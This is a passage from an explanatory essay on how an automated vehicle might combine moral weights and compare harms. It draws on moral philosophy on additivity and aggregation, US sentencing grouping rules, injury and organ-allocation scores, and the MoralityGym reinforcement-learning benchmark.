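| Multiply raw weights | Raises the weight if above 1, lowers it if below | Same as for a repeated rule | None | The weights and a meaningful unit |
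| Multiply ratios | Applies its ratio again | Raises the weight in proportion | None | A baseline for each kind of party |
| One minus the product | Raises the weight, by less each time | Raises the weight, by less each time | 1 | A meaningful scale from 0 to 1 |
| Highest in each group | No effect within its group | Raises the weight if it has its own group | The baseline plus each group's largest increment | Baselines and which rules share a ground |

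### Factors that affect one another

All these methods assume that each rule makes its own contribution. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, questioned a similar assumption behind a common kind of argument in moral philosophy. In the best-known example, James Rachels described two men who each set out to drown a cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and lets him die. The two men seem to behave equally badly, so Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die.

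As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Kagan objected that this conclusion doesn't follow from a single pair of cases. It follows only if a factor that makes a difference in one case makes a difference in every case, all else equal. Kagan traced this idea to the additive assumption that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. If factors can affect one another, whether someone kills or lets die might make no difference when comparing two would-be murderers but a large difference when comparing two doctors.

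Kagan's warning also applies to the test for double counting, which compares a case with and without one ground for weight. Comparing a child cyclist with an equally fragile adult cyclist shows how much childhood contributes to a cyclist's moral weight, but it might contribute more or less to the weight of someone in a car.

A designer can test whether a formula fits by setting weights for four kinds of people. Suppose an adult in another car gets 1.0, an adult cyclist 1.5 and a child in another car 1.4. The designer then decides, without using a formula, what a child cyclist should get. An answer of 1.9 fits adding increments, 2.1 fits multiplying ratios and 1.5 fits the highest-weight rule. If the answer is 1.2, childhood raises a person's weight by 0.4 in a car but lowers it by 0.3 on a bicycle. No single weight for childhood would then work in any of these formulas.

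Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks that Kagan's fallacy involves only a naive version of additivity, which ignores overlap. On the naive version, the value of "X and Y" is the value of X plus the value of Y. But "X and X" says no more than X, so X would have to be worth twice its own value, which is possible only if its value is zero. Brown's corrected formula is

value(X and Y) = value(X) + value(not-X or Y)

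The last term stands for what Y adds beyond the part it shares with X. Brown applies this to Kant's view that happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Adding happiness to virtue contributes the value of "not virtuous, or happy". Adding it to vice contributes the value of "virtuous, or happy". These are different statements, so one can have a positive value and the other a negative one.

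This saves additivity but makes it much less useful to a designer. Childhood would need one number for cyclists, another for people in cars and more for other settings. Brown himself argues that additivity, properly defined, places almost no limits on how someone values complete situations of this kind. If a formula can fit nearly any set of judgements, a designer cannot use it to work out what weight to give a combination that nobody has considered.

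### Holism about reasons

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that the same fact can be a strong reason in one situation and a weak reason, no reason or an opposing reason in another. This view is called holism. The opposite view, atomism, is that a reason has the same strength everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives several of Dancy's examples. A person's promise is normally a reason for him to keep it, but perhaps not if somebody forced him to make it. A person's enjoyment is normally a reason to help him do something, but not if he enjoys humiliating people. Someone's need for help gives a passer-by a stronger reason to help if nobody else is around.

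Numerical weights are compatible with holism. The model of Alcaraz and colleagues gives each reason a default weight that other facts can raise, lower or cancel. Dancy thinks that holism leads to particularism, the view that no finite set of principles can describe how reasons depend on context. If particularism is true, no registry could be complete. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the step from holism to particularism as doubtful, and a designer can accept the examples without accepting particularism.

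How a machine should represent a promise also depends on whether the promise is a reason in itself or a fact that modifies a reason. Many holists say that a parent may save her own child instead of two strangers because the parent-child relationship amplifies her reason to save the child. The passenger's weight of 1.2 likewise multiplies her harm, so a harm of 4 counts as 4.8 and a harm of 1 counts as 1.2. If breaking the promise were instead a separate wrong worth 0.8, that amount would be added to each harm, giving 4.8 and 1.8. A designer who thinks that the promise matters equally however badly the passenger is hurt should add a fixed amount instead of using a weight.

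### Reasons that are weaker together

Nair calls the joint force of several reasons their accrual. The accrual can be weaker than any one of the reasons alone. For example, heat and rain can each be a reason not to go for a run, but the two together can be a weaker reason. Maguire and Snedegar credit this example to the logicians Prakken and Horty.

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, proves that simple addition cannot represent a strong version of this case. Suppose someone ought to run if it is both hot and raining, or neither, but ought not to run if it is only one of these. In Keeling's model, a feature adds its weight when present and subtracts it when absent, and a negative total counts against running. If heat has weight *h* and rain has weight *r*, then heat without rain gives *h* − *r*, and rain without heat gives *r* − *h*. Both totals would have to be negative, which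 is impossible because they add up to zero.

Nair's strongest counterexample is about belief. John and Bill dislike each other and are rarely at the same party. Suppose that, out of 100 similar parties, John alone attends 40, Bill alone attends 40, both attend 5 and neither attends 15 (the numbers are invented). Before we learn who is coming to a party, there is an 80% chance that exactly one of them will come. Learning only that John is coming raises this to 40/45, or about 89%, and so does learning only that Bill is coming. Learning that both are coming reduces it to zero. These results follow from the rules of probability, so they don't depend on anyone's moral intuitions.

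Prakken and others have built formal systems of argument that deal with accrual, but Nair says none of them solves all of these problems. He also thinks such systems work more naturally with rankings of strength than with numbers. A programmer therefore cannot rely on this literature for a ready-made rule for combining weights.

### The additive theorist's replies

Defenders of addition usually answer that the troublesome reasons are derivative. Heat and rain count against a run only because they make it unpleasant, so only the unpleasantness has weight of its own. A machine could estimate the unpleasantness directly and then ignore the weather. The audit of the recurring example did something similar when it removed the child's fragility from her weight and counted it only in the injury estimate.

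The philosopher Chris Tucker defends a principle called Restricted Addition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle is that fundamental reasons add up if they don't overlap and if all conditions and modifiers stay fixed. This avoids the usual counterexamples, but it is less helpful when one party has several weights. The principle supports adding the dog's weighted harm to its owner's, because these are separate losses. But a moral weight is usually a modifier, and the principle applies only after the effect of the modifiers has been worked out. It therefore doesn't settle whether the child's weights of 1.5 and 1.4 should combine to give 1.9 or 2.1.

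The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz treats additivity as a guide to how values should be described, not as a fact discovered about them. He says a virtuous person's happiness is better than a vicious person's because it is deserved. If desert counts as a separate factor, the apparent interaction between virtue and happiness disappears. On this approach, when values don't add up, it is a sign that the designer has listed the wrong factors.

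That is good advice for someone revising a registry, but it makes additivity hard to test. Keeling points out that without an agreed list of ultimate reasons, a defender of additivity can always say that the reasons in a counterexample are derivative.

Keeling also has an objection based on ordinary cases. Sometimes two reasons are sufficient only together, as when someone wants a plant that both needs little water and flowers in summer. In other cases, either reason is sufficient alone, as when a shop is worth entering if it sells baked beans or purple scarves. If the two features have equal weights and all other considerations balance, an option with only one of them gets a total of zero in his model. Treating zero as enough gives the right answer for the shop but not for the plant, and treating it as too little does the reverse.

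This is less of a problem for a vehicle, because the child's weights have to outweigh the harm from its other options. When braking scores 4.8, the child's two special rules are sufficient only together. If the passenger had no extra weight, braking would score 4.0, and either rule would be sufficient alone. Adding increments produces both results with the same method. Keeling allows for this, since he does not intend his proof to cover cases where the other considerations are unbalanced.

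### What a designer has to know about the grounds

Adding full weights is correct only if they have no part in common, not even the weight for being a person. Adding increments requires less, but each ground for extra weight must still be separate and must add the same amount whatever else is true of the party. Adults' duty to protect children might meet these conditions if it is equally strong whether the child is on a bicycle or in a car.

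Multiplying ratios is correct if each ground raises the importance of a harm by a fixed proportion. This is equivalent to adding the logarithms of the ratios (log 1.5 + log 1.4 = log 2.1). Designers therefore have to decide whether a ground adds a fixed amount to a harm's importance or raises it by a percentage, and they cannot learn this from a survey that asks about only one ground at a time.

This question has a clearer answer for evidence. *Nair on adding up reasons* describes a measure of evidence strength, which is the logarithm of the ratio between how likely an observation is if a hypothesis is true and how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. The strengths of two observations add up, so their ratios multiply, if the observations are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Suppose a camera reading is four times as likely if a dark shape is a person than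 if it is not, and a laser reading is three times as likely. Together they are 4 × 3 = 12 times as likely, provided that the sensors' errors are independent. If fog can make both sensors mistake a bin bag for a person, the combined ratio may be much lower. Engineers can test sensors for such shared errors, but they have no comparable test for whether two moral grounds are independent.

The formula that subtracts a product from 1 makes most sense when the weights are themselves probabilities. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one ground gives a being full moral status and, independently, an 80% chance that another does. The chance that at least one does is 86%. The formula would be wrong if the grounds came from rival theories, at most one of which could be true. A cap needs a different justification, such as a belief that no person should count more than one and a half times as much as another.

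To group rules, the designer must know which ones share a ground, but not how much of each weight comes from it. Grouping therefore suits weights that somebody set by intuition. It still undercounts if rules in the same group also have separate grounds, as the child's rules do.

Some weights shouldn't be combined because they measure different things. Many philosophers distinguish a reason's justifying weight, which is how strongly it counts towards making an action permissible, from its requiring weight, which is how strongly it counts towards making the action obligatory. In one example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bystander could save a child from a burning building but would suffer severe burns. Avoiding the burns has a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 5, while saving the child has 100 of each. The bystander is permitted to stay outside because the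 justifying weight of avoiding the burns (500) exceeds the requiring weight of saving the child (100). Staying outside isn't obligatory, because the requiring weight of avoiding the burns (5) is less than the justifying weight of saving the child (100). Adding the 500 and the 5 would give a number that can't be used to determine either result. Similarly, if the operator's promise permits the vehicle to favour its passenger without obliging it to, a single weight of 1.2 can't represent this, whichever method produced it.

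## What do law and medicine do when several weights fit one person?

Courts and hospitals also have to turn several facts about one person into a single number. Their rules are public, and some have been in use for decades. Most use the highest number where the facts overlap and add the numbers where they don't.

### Sentencing in US federal courts

A federal judge in the United States works out an offence level from 1 to 43. This level and the offender's criminal record determine a recommended range of months in prison. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) show that the guidelines usually add up the levels for several aggravating facts about one crime. For example, someone who leads a group that grows marijuana on public land and dumps toxic waste there gets 2 extra levels for the land and 2 for the waste.

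For some lists of facts, the guidelines instead require the judge to "apply the greatest" increase. Making methamphetamine in a home where a child lives adds 3 levels, and making it in a way that seriously endangers a child's life adds 6. If both are true, the judge adds 6, not 9. Other instructions prevent double counting between two particular rules. If a dealer gets extra levels for knowingly selling drugs to a child or a pregnant woman, the judge may not also count the buyer under the general rule for vulnerable victims. The child cyclist's two special rules pose the same problem, which the sentencing guidelines solve by naming the two rules that overlap.

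A similar problem arises when a prosecutor brings several charges. One act can break several laws, just as one feature of a person can fit several rules in a registry. The U.S. Sentencing Commission wants significant extra crimes to add to the punishment, but it doesn't want the sentence to depend on how many charges the prosecutor chose to file. Its original method had three steps:

1. Group the charges that involve substantially the same harm. Kidnapping a man and assaulting him during the kidnapping belong in one group. Shooting at the same officer on two different days makes two groups.
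2. Give each group the highest offence level of any charge in it. For crimes such as fraud and drug dealing, add up the money or the drugs and use the level for the total.
3. Start from the group with the highest level and add up to 5 levels for the others. The top group counts as one unit. Every other group counts as one unit if it is at most 4 levels lower, half a unit if it is 5 to 8 levels lower, and nothing if it is further below. Two units add 2 levels, for example, and two and a half or three add 3.

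In one case from the Commission's files, a man robbed four banks. Three of the robberies had a level of 22, and the fourth had a level of 28 because he showed a gun and took $21,000. The worst robbery counted as one unit, and the other three counted as half a unit each because they were 6 levels lower. The total of two and a half units added 3 levels to the 28, for a final level of 31.

This is close to taking the highest increment in each group and adding across groups, except that further groups add less and less. The Commission gave lesser crimes only half a unit because counting them fully could add more punishment than prosecuting them separately would.

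Courts found these rules confusing and sometimes misapplied them, especially when deciding which crimes were related. The amendments effective 1 November 2026 replace them with a simpler procedure. Judges still add up amounts of money and drugs. For crimes such as robbery and assault, they take the highest level and add 2 levels for two charges, 3 for three, 4 for four or five, and 5 for six or more. They add these levels only if the charges come under the same guideline and involve different victims, or the same victim on different occasions. The bank robber would now get 28 + 4 = 32. If the charges come under different guidelines, only the highest result counts.

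The difference is clearer in a case with three charges at levels 15, 10 and 10, each with a different victim. The ranges below are for someone with little or no criminal record.

| Method | Level | Months in prison |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 17 | 24–30 |
| New rules, three robberies | 18 | 27–33 |
| New rules, three crimes under different guidelines | 15 | 18–24 |
| Three separate sentences, served one after another | – | 30–48 |

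The new rules add levels for repeated crimes of one kind and ignore lesser crimes of other kinds. This is odd if the aim is to count separate harms, because a burglary and an assault have less in common than two assaults. The Commission chose these situations because judges had most often added levels in them before.

In *Multiple Counts* (2026), the U.S. Sentencing Commission also estimated the effect of the change. The rules for several charges applied to 10,807 of the 58,526 people sentenced in the 2024 fiscal year whose records were complete. The new procedure would leave the sentence unchanged in an estimated 93% of those cases, and the average sentence would fall from 99.5 months to 98.9.

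This is encouraging for a designer who can't say exactly how far two weighting rules overlap, since a crude rule can come very close to a careful one. But the Commission could set the new increases by looking at thousands of earlier sentences, and a vehicle designer has no such archive. Agreement with earlier sentences also doesn't show that those sentences were right.

Offence levels also differ from moral weights in that they measure how serious a person's crime was, including how much he is to blame, and determine what the state may do to him. Limiting the total makes sense because too high a level keeps someone in prison longer than he deserves. That reasoning doesn't support limiting a victim's moral weight, since setting it too low makes the vehicle more likely to hit her.

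### Injury scores

Doctors grade each injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), from 1 (minor) to 6 (most severe). Many patients have several injuries, so researchers summarise the grades. *Older age and post-traumatic organ failure*, a study of 34,469 elderly patients with major trauma, uses two common summaries. The first, the maximum AIS, is the grade of the worst injury. The study reports it for each body region, though other researchers also use it for the whole body. The second, the Injury Severity Score, is the sum of the squares of the highest grades in the three worst-injured regions.

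| Worst grade in each injured region | Maximum AIS for the whole body | Injury Severity Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3, 3, 2 | 3 | 9 + 9 + 4 = 22 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 |

The maximum is the same for the first two patients, although one has two more injured regions. The Injury Severity Score differs between them, but it is higher for the second patient than for the third, whose single injury is worse than any of hers. It is also the same for the first and last patients. Squaring makes severe injuries count for more than in a plain sum, so the score is a compromise between how bad the worst injury is and how many there are. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2017) note in *An injury mortality prediction based on the anatomic injury scale* that many researchers regard the score as the "gold standard" even though it is only a sum of squares.

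Within a body region, the Injury Severity Score works like the highest-weight rule. This limits overlap, since one blow to the chest often causes several injuries there, but it can also leave out serious injuries. A patient with two head injuries of grade 4 scores 16, the same as a patient with one. A later version, the New Injury Severity Score, uses the three worst injuries wherever they are, and gives the first patient 32.

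Unlike moral weights, these scores can be tested against hospital records of which patients died. The closest test of using only the worst injury against combining several injuries uses a different score, ICISS, which estimates the chance of survival from hospital diagnosis codes. Each kind of injury has a survival rate, the proportion of past patients with that injury who lived. One version of ICISS multiplies the rates for all of a patient's injuries, and another uses only the lowest rate. With invented rates of 0.95 for broken ribs and 0.90 for a punctured lung, the first version gives 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 and the second gives 0.90.

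*Identification and internal validation of models for predicting survival and ICU admission* found that the worst injury alone predicted death within 90 days better than the product did, but the difference was too small to matter to doctors. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the study's models assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 89% to 92% of the time. The models also used facts such as age and other illnesses, so this accuracy did not come from the injury score alone.

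Double counting may partly explain why the product did no better. Some past patients with broken ribs also had a punctured lung, and some of those patients died of the lung injury. The survival rate for broken ribs therefore already reflects some deaths from lung injuries, and multiplying the two rates counts those deaths again. Using the lowest rate avoids this, but it ignores any danger the broken ribs add.

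The result doesn't show that the maximum AIS predicts death better than the Injury Severity Score, which combines injuries differently. *Older age and post-traumatic organ failure* prefers a third score, RISC II, which uses a patient's two most severe injuries and predicts death better than the Injury Severity Score or its newer version. But RISC II also uses age, sex, earlier health and laboratory results, so its success may have little to do with how it combines injuries. Rau, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks*, also question whether injuries with the same grade are equally dangerous. If they aren't, no way of combining the grades can fully correct for the difference.

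Injury scores measure severity, so they are most useful to a designer for estimating how serious a harm is. If the vehicle predicts that the child will break an arm and hit her head, it has to combine the two injuries before it applies any moral weight, and the designer can use hospital records to find which method of combining them works best. Those records can't settle whether she should get extra weight both as a child and as a cyclist, because a vehicle that gave her a weight of 1.5 and one that gave her 1.9 could predict exactly the same injuries and deaths.

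### Transplant scores

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, and it uses the highest-weight rule for livers. Every candidate has a score calculated from laboratory results, and some also have an exception score. OPTN's policies from October 2024 define the score used for allocation as the "highest exception or calculated" score available to the candidate. Someone with a calculated score of 12 and an exception score of 28 therefore has a score of 28, rather than the sum of 40.

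The calculated score is meant to reflect how likely the candidate is to die on the waiting list within three months (OPTN, 2021). It is inaccurate for some patients. For example, a person with liver cancer may have fairly good laboratory results while the tumour grows. OPTN (2020) says its national review board exists to give fair access to candidates whose calculated score doesn't reflect their medical urgency.

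Both scores are meant to measure the same urgency, so adding them would make no sense. Averaging them would bring back part of the error the exception exists to correct. Taking the higher one also protects a patient whose condition worsens. If her laboratory results deteriorate and her calculated score rises from 12 to 31, she moves up to 31 without a new exception.

As with any highest-weight rule, an exception score that is too high would override an accurate calculated score, so someone has to review the exceptions. UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) reports that candidates refused an exception for liver cancer had more aggressive cancers than those who received one. This suggests reviewers consider more than urgency, probably because an aggressive cancer is more likely to return after a transplant.

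A designer could copy the liver rule when one number corrects another that is known to be too low. For example, if crash software underestimates injuries to children, the vehicle could use the larger of its usual estimate and a separate estimate for children. This reasoning doesn't apply to the child's weights of 1.5 and 1.4, because neither was meant to correct the other.

OPTN allocates lungs by adding points for several components. Its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the share of the available points that each component can contribute. The revised shares took effect through an emergency action while the formal process for adopting them continued.

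| Component | What it reflects | Earlier share | Revised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival | Expected survival over one year on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Outcome after transplant | Expected survival over five years | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology | Blood type, antibodies or height that make a match hard to find | 15% | 14.2% |
| Patient access | Being under 18, or having donated an organ while alive | 25% | 23.6% |
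| Placement efficiency | Closeness of the donor hospital to the transplant hospital | 10% | 15% |

Addition suits this score better than it would suit the liver score, because the components measure different things. Patients with blood type O have a harder time finding a lung, however ill they are, because only type O donors are compatible. The fixed shares also cap each component, so even the most urgent candidate can get no more than 23.6% of the available points from urgency.

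Some overlap is still possible. Being under 18 is worth 18.9% of the points, and children under 12 also receive assigned points for waiting-list survival and outcome after transplant. If the points for being under 18 represent the years a child has ahead of her, they partly repeat the outcome points, though those cover only five years and leave out most of a child's expected life. Whether her age counts twice depends on what OPTN intends the points for being under 18 to represent, which the percentages alone don't show.

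The size of the shares matters as much as the decision to add them. Suppose that, under the earlier shares, Ana had 43.5 points for everything except placement and 2 for placement, while Raj had 37 and 8. Ana led 45.5 to 45. The revision multiplies the other points by 85/90 and the placement points by 1.5, so Raj now leads 46.9 to 44.1 and would get the lung, although nothing about either patient has changed.

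OPTN revised the shares because hospitals were increasingly giving lungs to patients out of the official order, and it hoped that shorter distances would make the order easier to follow. Many public comments oppose the proposal. Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, who direct a lung transplant programme in Florida, argue that it will disadvantage older patients who depend on organs from further away. According to Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University found that giving more weight to distance particularly lowers the priority of patients who are hard to match, such as those with blood type O.

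Outcomes can reveal some mistakes in a score like this. In another comment on the OPTN proposal, Neeraj Sinha writes that transplants for patients with blood type O fell unexpectedly after the lung score came into use in March 2023. OPTN gave these patients more points that September, and their transplant rate improved. He objects that the new revision takes away some of those points to solve an unrelated problem.

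The lung score is the closest of these examples to a set of moral weights, because it combines urgency and expected benefit with fairness, gratitude to former donors and practical convenience. Survival data can show whether OPTN predicts deaths accurately, and transplant rates can show whether a group receives transplants less often than others. Neither can determine how much a shorter journey should count against a greater risk of death, or whether someone who once donated a kidney should receive 4.7% of the points, twice that or none.

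## How should weighted harms to different parties be compared?

A lung score adds up facts about one patient, but a vehicle has to compare harms to different parties. Once each party has a single weight, the machine can work out every weighted harm. It then has to choose between an action that badly hurts one party and an action that hurts several parties less. There are four main methods:

1. Add all the weighted harms and choose the lowest total.
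2. Rank the kinds of party. The machine compares harms to the highest kind first, and lower kinds only break ties.
3. Choose the action whose worst single weighted harm is smallest.
4. Add only the harms serious enough to compete with the gravest one, and ignore the rest.

The table applies these methods to the running example, using the highest of each party's original weights. The ranking puts people above animals. The last method counts a harm only if it is at least half the largest weighted harm under any action, so the cut-off is 2.4.

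| Method | Brake | Swerve left | Swerve right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | Hit the child |
| Rank people above animals (harm to people only) | 4.8 | 4.5 | 1.0 | Hit the dog |
| Worst single harm | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Hit the dog |
| Add only harms of at least 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.0 | Hit the dog |

Only the first method counts both the dog's 4.0 and its owner's 1.0. With the audited weights, all four methods hit the dog.

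### One death or a pinch for everyone

The designer of the amateur ethics calculator imagined a switch that kills one person if flipped. If nobody flips it, everyone in the world gets a pinch. Suppose a death counts as 1,000,000 and a pinch as 0.001. Eight billion pinches then add up to 8,000,000, so a machine that adds up all the harms flips the switch and kills the person.

The designer suggested not counting the pain of people who would not want someone to die to save them from a pinch. On these numbers, more than seven-eighths of the world would have to feel that way before the machine spared the person. Making the pinch count for less only raises the number of pinches it takes to outweigh a death.

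A designer would have to rank kinds of harm rather than kinds of party, because everyone involved is a person. With either the worst-harm method or the method with a cut-off, the machine would choose the pinches, however many there are.

The worst-harm method treats one death and five deaths as equally bad. Baum and Slavkovik list four minimal conditions for combining moral values, including that adding something good must improve the total. For a score that counts harms, this means that a further harm must make the score worse. The worst-harm method fails this condition because four more deaths don't change the largest harm. A designer can partly repair it by breaking ties with the second-worst harm, which is a death if five people die and nothing if only one does.

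### Taurek's doubt about numbers

Some philosophers don't think a tie between equal harms has to be broken in favour of the larger group. Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) discusses a drug that can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five people, who need a fifth each. If he had no special concern for any of them, Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an equal chance of being saved. He would do the same for fifty people against one.

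Taurek's argument starts with a case where David, the one person, owns the drug. Taurek thinks that David may use it to save his own life and that the five cannot complain. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose only his own life, so nobody suffers a loss five times as great as David's. Taurek claims that if David may save himself, a friend who owns the drug may save David too. He concludes that there is no general duty to save the larger number.

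Taurek would rescue five valuable objects from a fire rather than one, because together they are worth more to him. He thinks people are different, because a person's loss matters chiefly for what it means to that person. Likewise, he says that many people's mild headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine.

The step from David to his friend has a consequence that many people reject. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, illustrates it with a choice between saving one stranger's life and saving another stranger's arm. The second stranger may keep his arm rather than save the first one's life. If a bystander's duties must match his, the bystander has no duty to save the life rather than the arm. Taurek accepts this. Parfit asks whether any difference between the bystander and the second stranger could give only the bystander that duty. One plausible answer is that the bystander would not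 lose his own arm. A vehicle has no limbs or friends to protect, so a permission based on what people may do for themselves seems a weak guide to programming it.

Other critics argue directly that the number of people at stake matters. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, argues that numbers are always relevant and may sometimes be decisive. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* agrees that numbers count but allows tossing a coin to decide whether to save 1,000,000 people or 1,000,001, because the value of tossing a coin might outweigh the value of saving one more person.

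Cohen (2014), in *Don't Count on Taurek*, argues that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. Taurek admits that overlapping groups are a difficulty. Suppose the options are to save Ann, to save Ann and Ben, or to save Cara. Tossing a coin between Ann and Cara suggests that saving Ann is exactly as good as saving Cara. Tossing a coin between the pair and Cara suggests that saving the pair is also exactly as good as saving Cara. But saving both Ann and Ben is clearly better than saving only Ann. A machine that gives each option one score can't reproduce all three judgements, because if two options each have the same score as the third, they must have the same score as each other.

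Comparing people's losses one pair at a time causes a similar problem. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) gives an example in which Tom, Dick and Harriet have welfare levels of (1, 2, 3) in one outcome and (3, 1, 2) in another. The same levels occur in both, so an impartial observer would normally call them equally good. But Tom gains 2 from the change while each of the others loses only 1, so the strongest individual claim favours the second outcome. With a third outcome, (2, 3, 1), Dick's claim favours the third over the second, and Harriet's favours the first over the third, so the machine's rankings would form a cycle. The worst-harm method avoids this if it measures every harm from a fixed default, as the running example does.

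### Which harms are serious enough to count?

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon gives a case in which adding up people's harms seems wrong, though nobody dies. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if the rescuers wait. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable.

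Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes the case and doubts that most people share the intuition. Risk raises another difficulty. Broadcasters accept a small chance that a technician will be badly hurt so that millions of people can watch football. If no amount of entertainment could outweigh one person's agony, it is hard to see why a small chance of that agony should be acceptable.

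Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a view he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims, on which the number of people affected matters in some cases but not in others. Saving enough people from being permanently bedridden can take priority over saving one life, but preventing very minor harms never can, no matter how many people would suffer them.

In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) decides which claims are relevant, and so should be added up, by asking what the person with the lesser claim could permissibly do for herself. Someone facing paraplegia may use her own resources to prevent it, even if a stranger then dies of an illness those resources could have cured, so her claim is relevant to a claim to life. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so a claim to be spared a headache is irrelevant to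 a claim to life. Taurek also starts from what people may do for themselves, but he uses it to argue that bystanders have the same permission.

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64% thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but no number of headaches could. 31% thought that neither could, and 4% thought that both could, as simple addition of the harms implies. Voorhoeve says the sample is unrepresentative.

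One objection is that the view merely combines two incompatible theories to get the popular answers. Voorhoeve replies that it is normal to test a principle against judgements about cases, and that his principle also rests on sympathy with each person taken separately. Van Gils discusses further objections, including that the test begs the question and that cases with three or more groups pose a problem.

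For a machine, the most serious objection is that priorities can depend on which other options are available. Suppose one action harms one person by 4 and another harms five people by 2 each. With a cut-off at half the largest harm, all six people count, and the machine chooses the first action because its total harm is 4 rather than 10. Adding a third action that would harm somebody by 7 changes this decision, even though the machine would never choose the third action. The cut-off rises from 2 to 3.5, so the five people no longer count and the machine harms them instead. Voorhoeve argues that this kind of dependence is not implausible, but an engineer would have to keep irrelevant extreme actions off the list of candidates.

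Voorhoeve also considers only naturally occurring harms and outcomes that are certain, while a vehicle causes harm and the results of its actions are rarely certain. A small risk of death may fall below the cut-off if the vehicle compares expected harms, but the same risk can exclude every lesser harm if the vehicle ignores probability.

### Systems that rank

*MoralityGym* contains 98 simulated dilemmas, mostly variations on the trolley problem, in which a robot has to reach a goal while runaway trolleys threaten people, animals or other robots. It can pull levers to divert a trolley, or push someone onto the track. The designers rank several moral norms and score how well the robot follows each one, from 0 to 1. They then turn the ranking into weights. The lowest of *k* norms has a weight of 1, and each higher weight follows from those below it:

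*w*ᵢ₋₁ = (*w*ᵢ + *w*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *w*ₖ + 1) / β

Here β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that the designers consider significant. One of their rankings puts harm to humans first, then harm to animals, then harm to robots. With β = 0.01, the weights are

- robots: 1
- animals: (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200
- humans: (200 + 1 + 1) / 0.01 = 20,200

An improvement of 0.01 in the score for humans is worth 202 points, while perfect scores for animals and robots together are worth 201. These finite weights can act like a strict ranking because no norm's score can exceed 1, however many animals are in danger. The ranking no longer holds for differences in the human score smaller than the chosen resolution of 0.01. If five people are present, a 4% risk of harming one of them loses 0.04 × 1/5 × 20,200 ≈ 162 points, which is less than the loss from harming every animal.

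The weights can also give nearly equal scores to options with very different death tolls. In one dilemma, five people die if the robot does nothing, three die if it pulls a lever, and one dies if it pushes him. Suppose the ranking puts avoiding direct personal harm first, with a weight of 200, and reducing deaths second, with a weight of 1. Doing nothing then scores 200/201 ≈ 0.995, pulling the lever 0.997 and pushing 0.004. Two more people die if the robot does nothing than if it pulls the lever, but its score is only 0.002 lower.

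The researchers tested several forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. PPO, a standard method, learned only from rewards for reaching the goal quickly and unharmed. "Shaped" PPO also lost reward for violating the norms. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO were meant to keep violations below a limit. The table gives three of the 14 results.

| Dilemma and top norm | Random actions | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO |
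|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a lever; harm the fewest humans | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Push or pull a lever; avoid personal harm to humans | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| The same with self-sacrifice as an option | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

Shaped PPO had the best score in all 14 cases. PPO had no training on the norms and, unsurprisingly, did worse than random actions in 12. PPO-Lagrangian did worse than random actions in 13, even though it had been given the moral costs. Writing down a good ranking therefore does not ensure that a program will follow it. The researchers also note that a strict ranking cannot represent two norms as equally important.

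The ethics calculator's designer later proposed a "conscience calculator", which ranks an AI system's possible wrongs instead of its possible victims. The higher of its two main levels includes murder, child abuse and torturing an animal. The lower level includes lying, stealing and killing an animal without causing it major pain. Wrongs on the same level can outweigh one another, but no number of lower-level wrongs can outweigh a higher-level one, so the system would pinch any number of people to avoid killing one.

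Pain has no obvious point at which it moves from the lower level to the higher one. The designer suggests splitting uncertain cases, so if an hour of some pain has a 55% chance of counting as major, 55% of its weight goes on the higher level. This avoids a sudden jump but weakens the ranking, because a milder pain with a 1% chance of being major also has 1% of its weight on the higher level, and enough people with that pain could outweigh a murder.

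### A planner that mixes the methods

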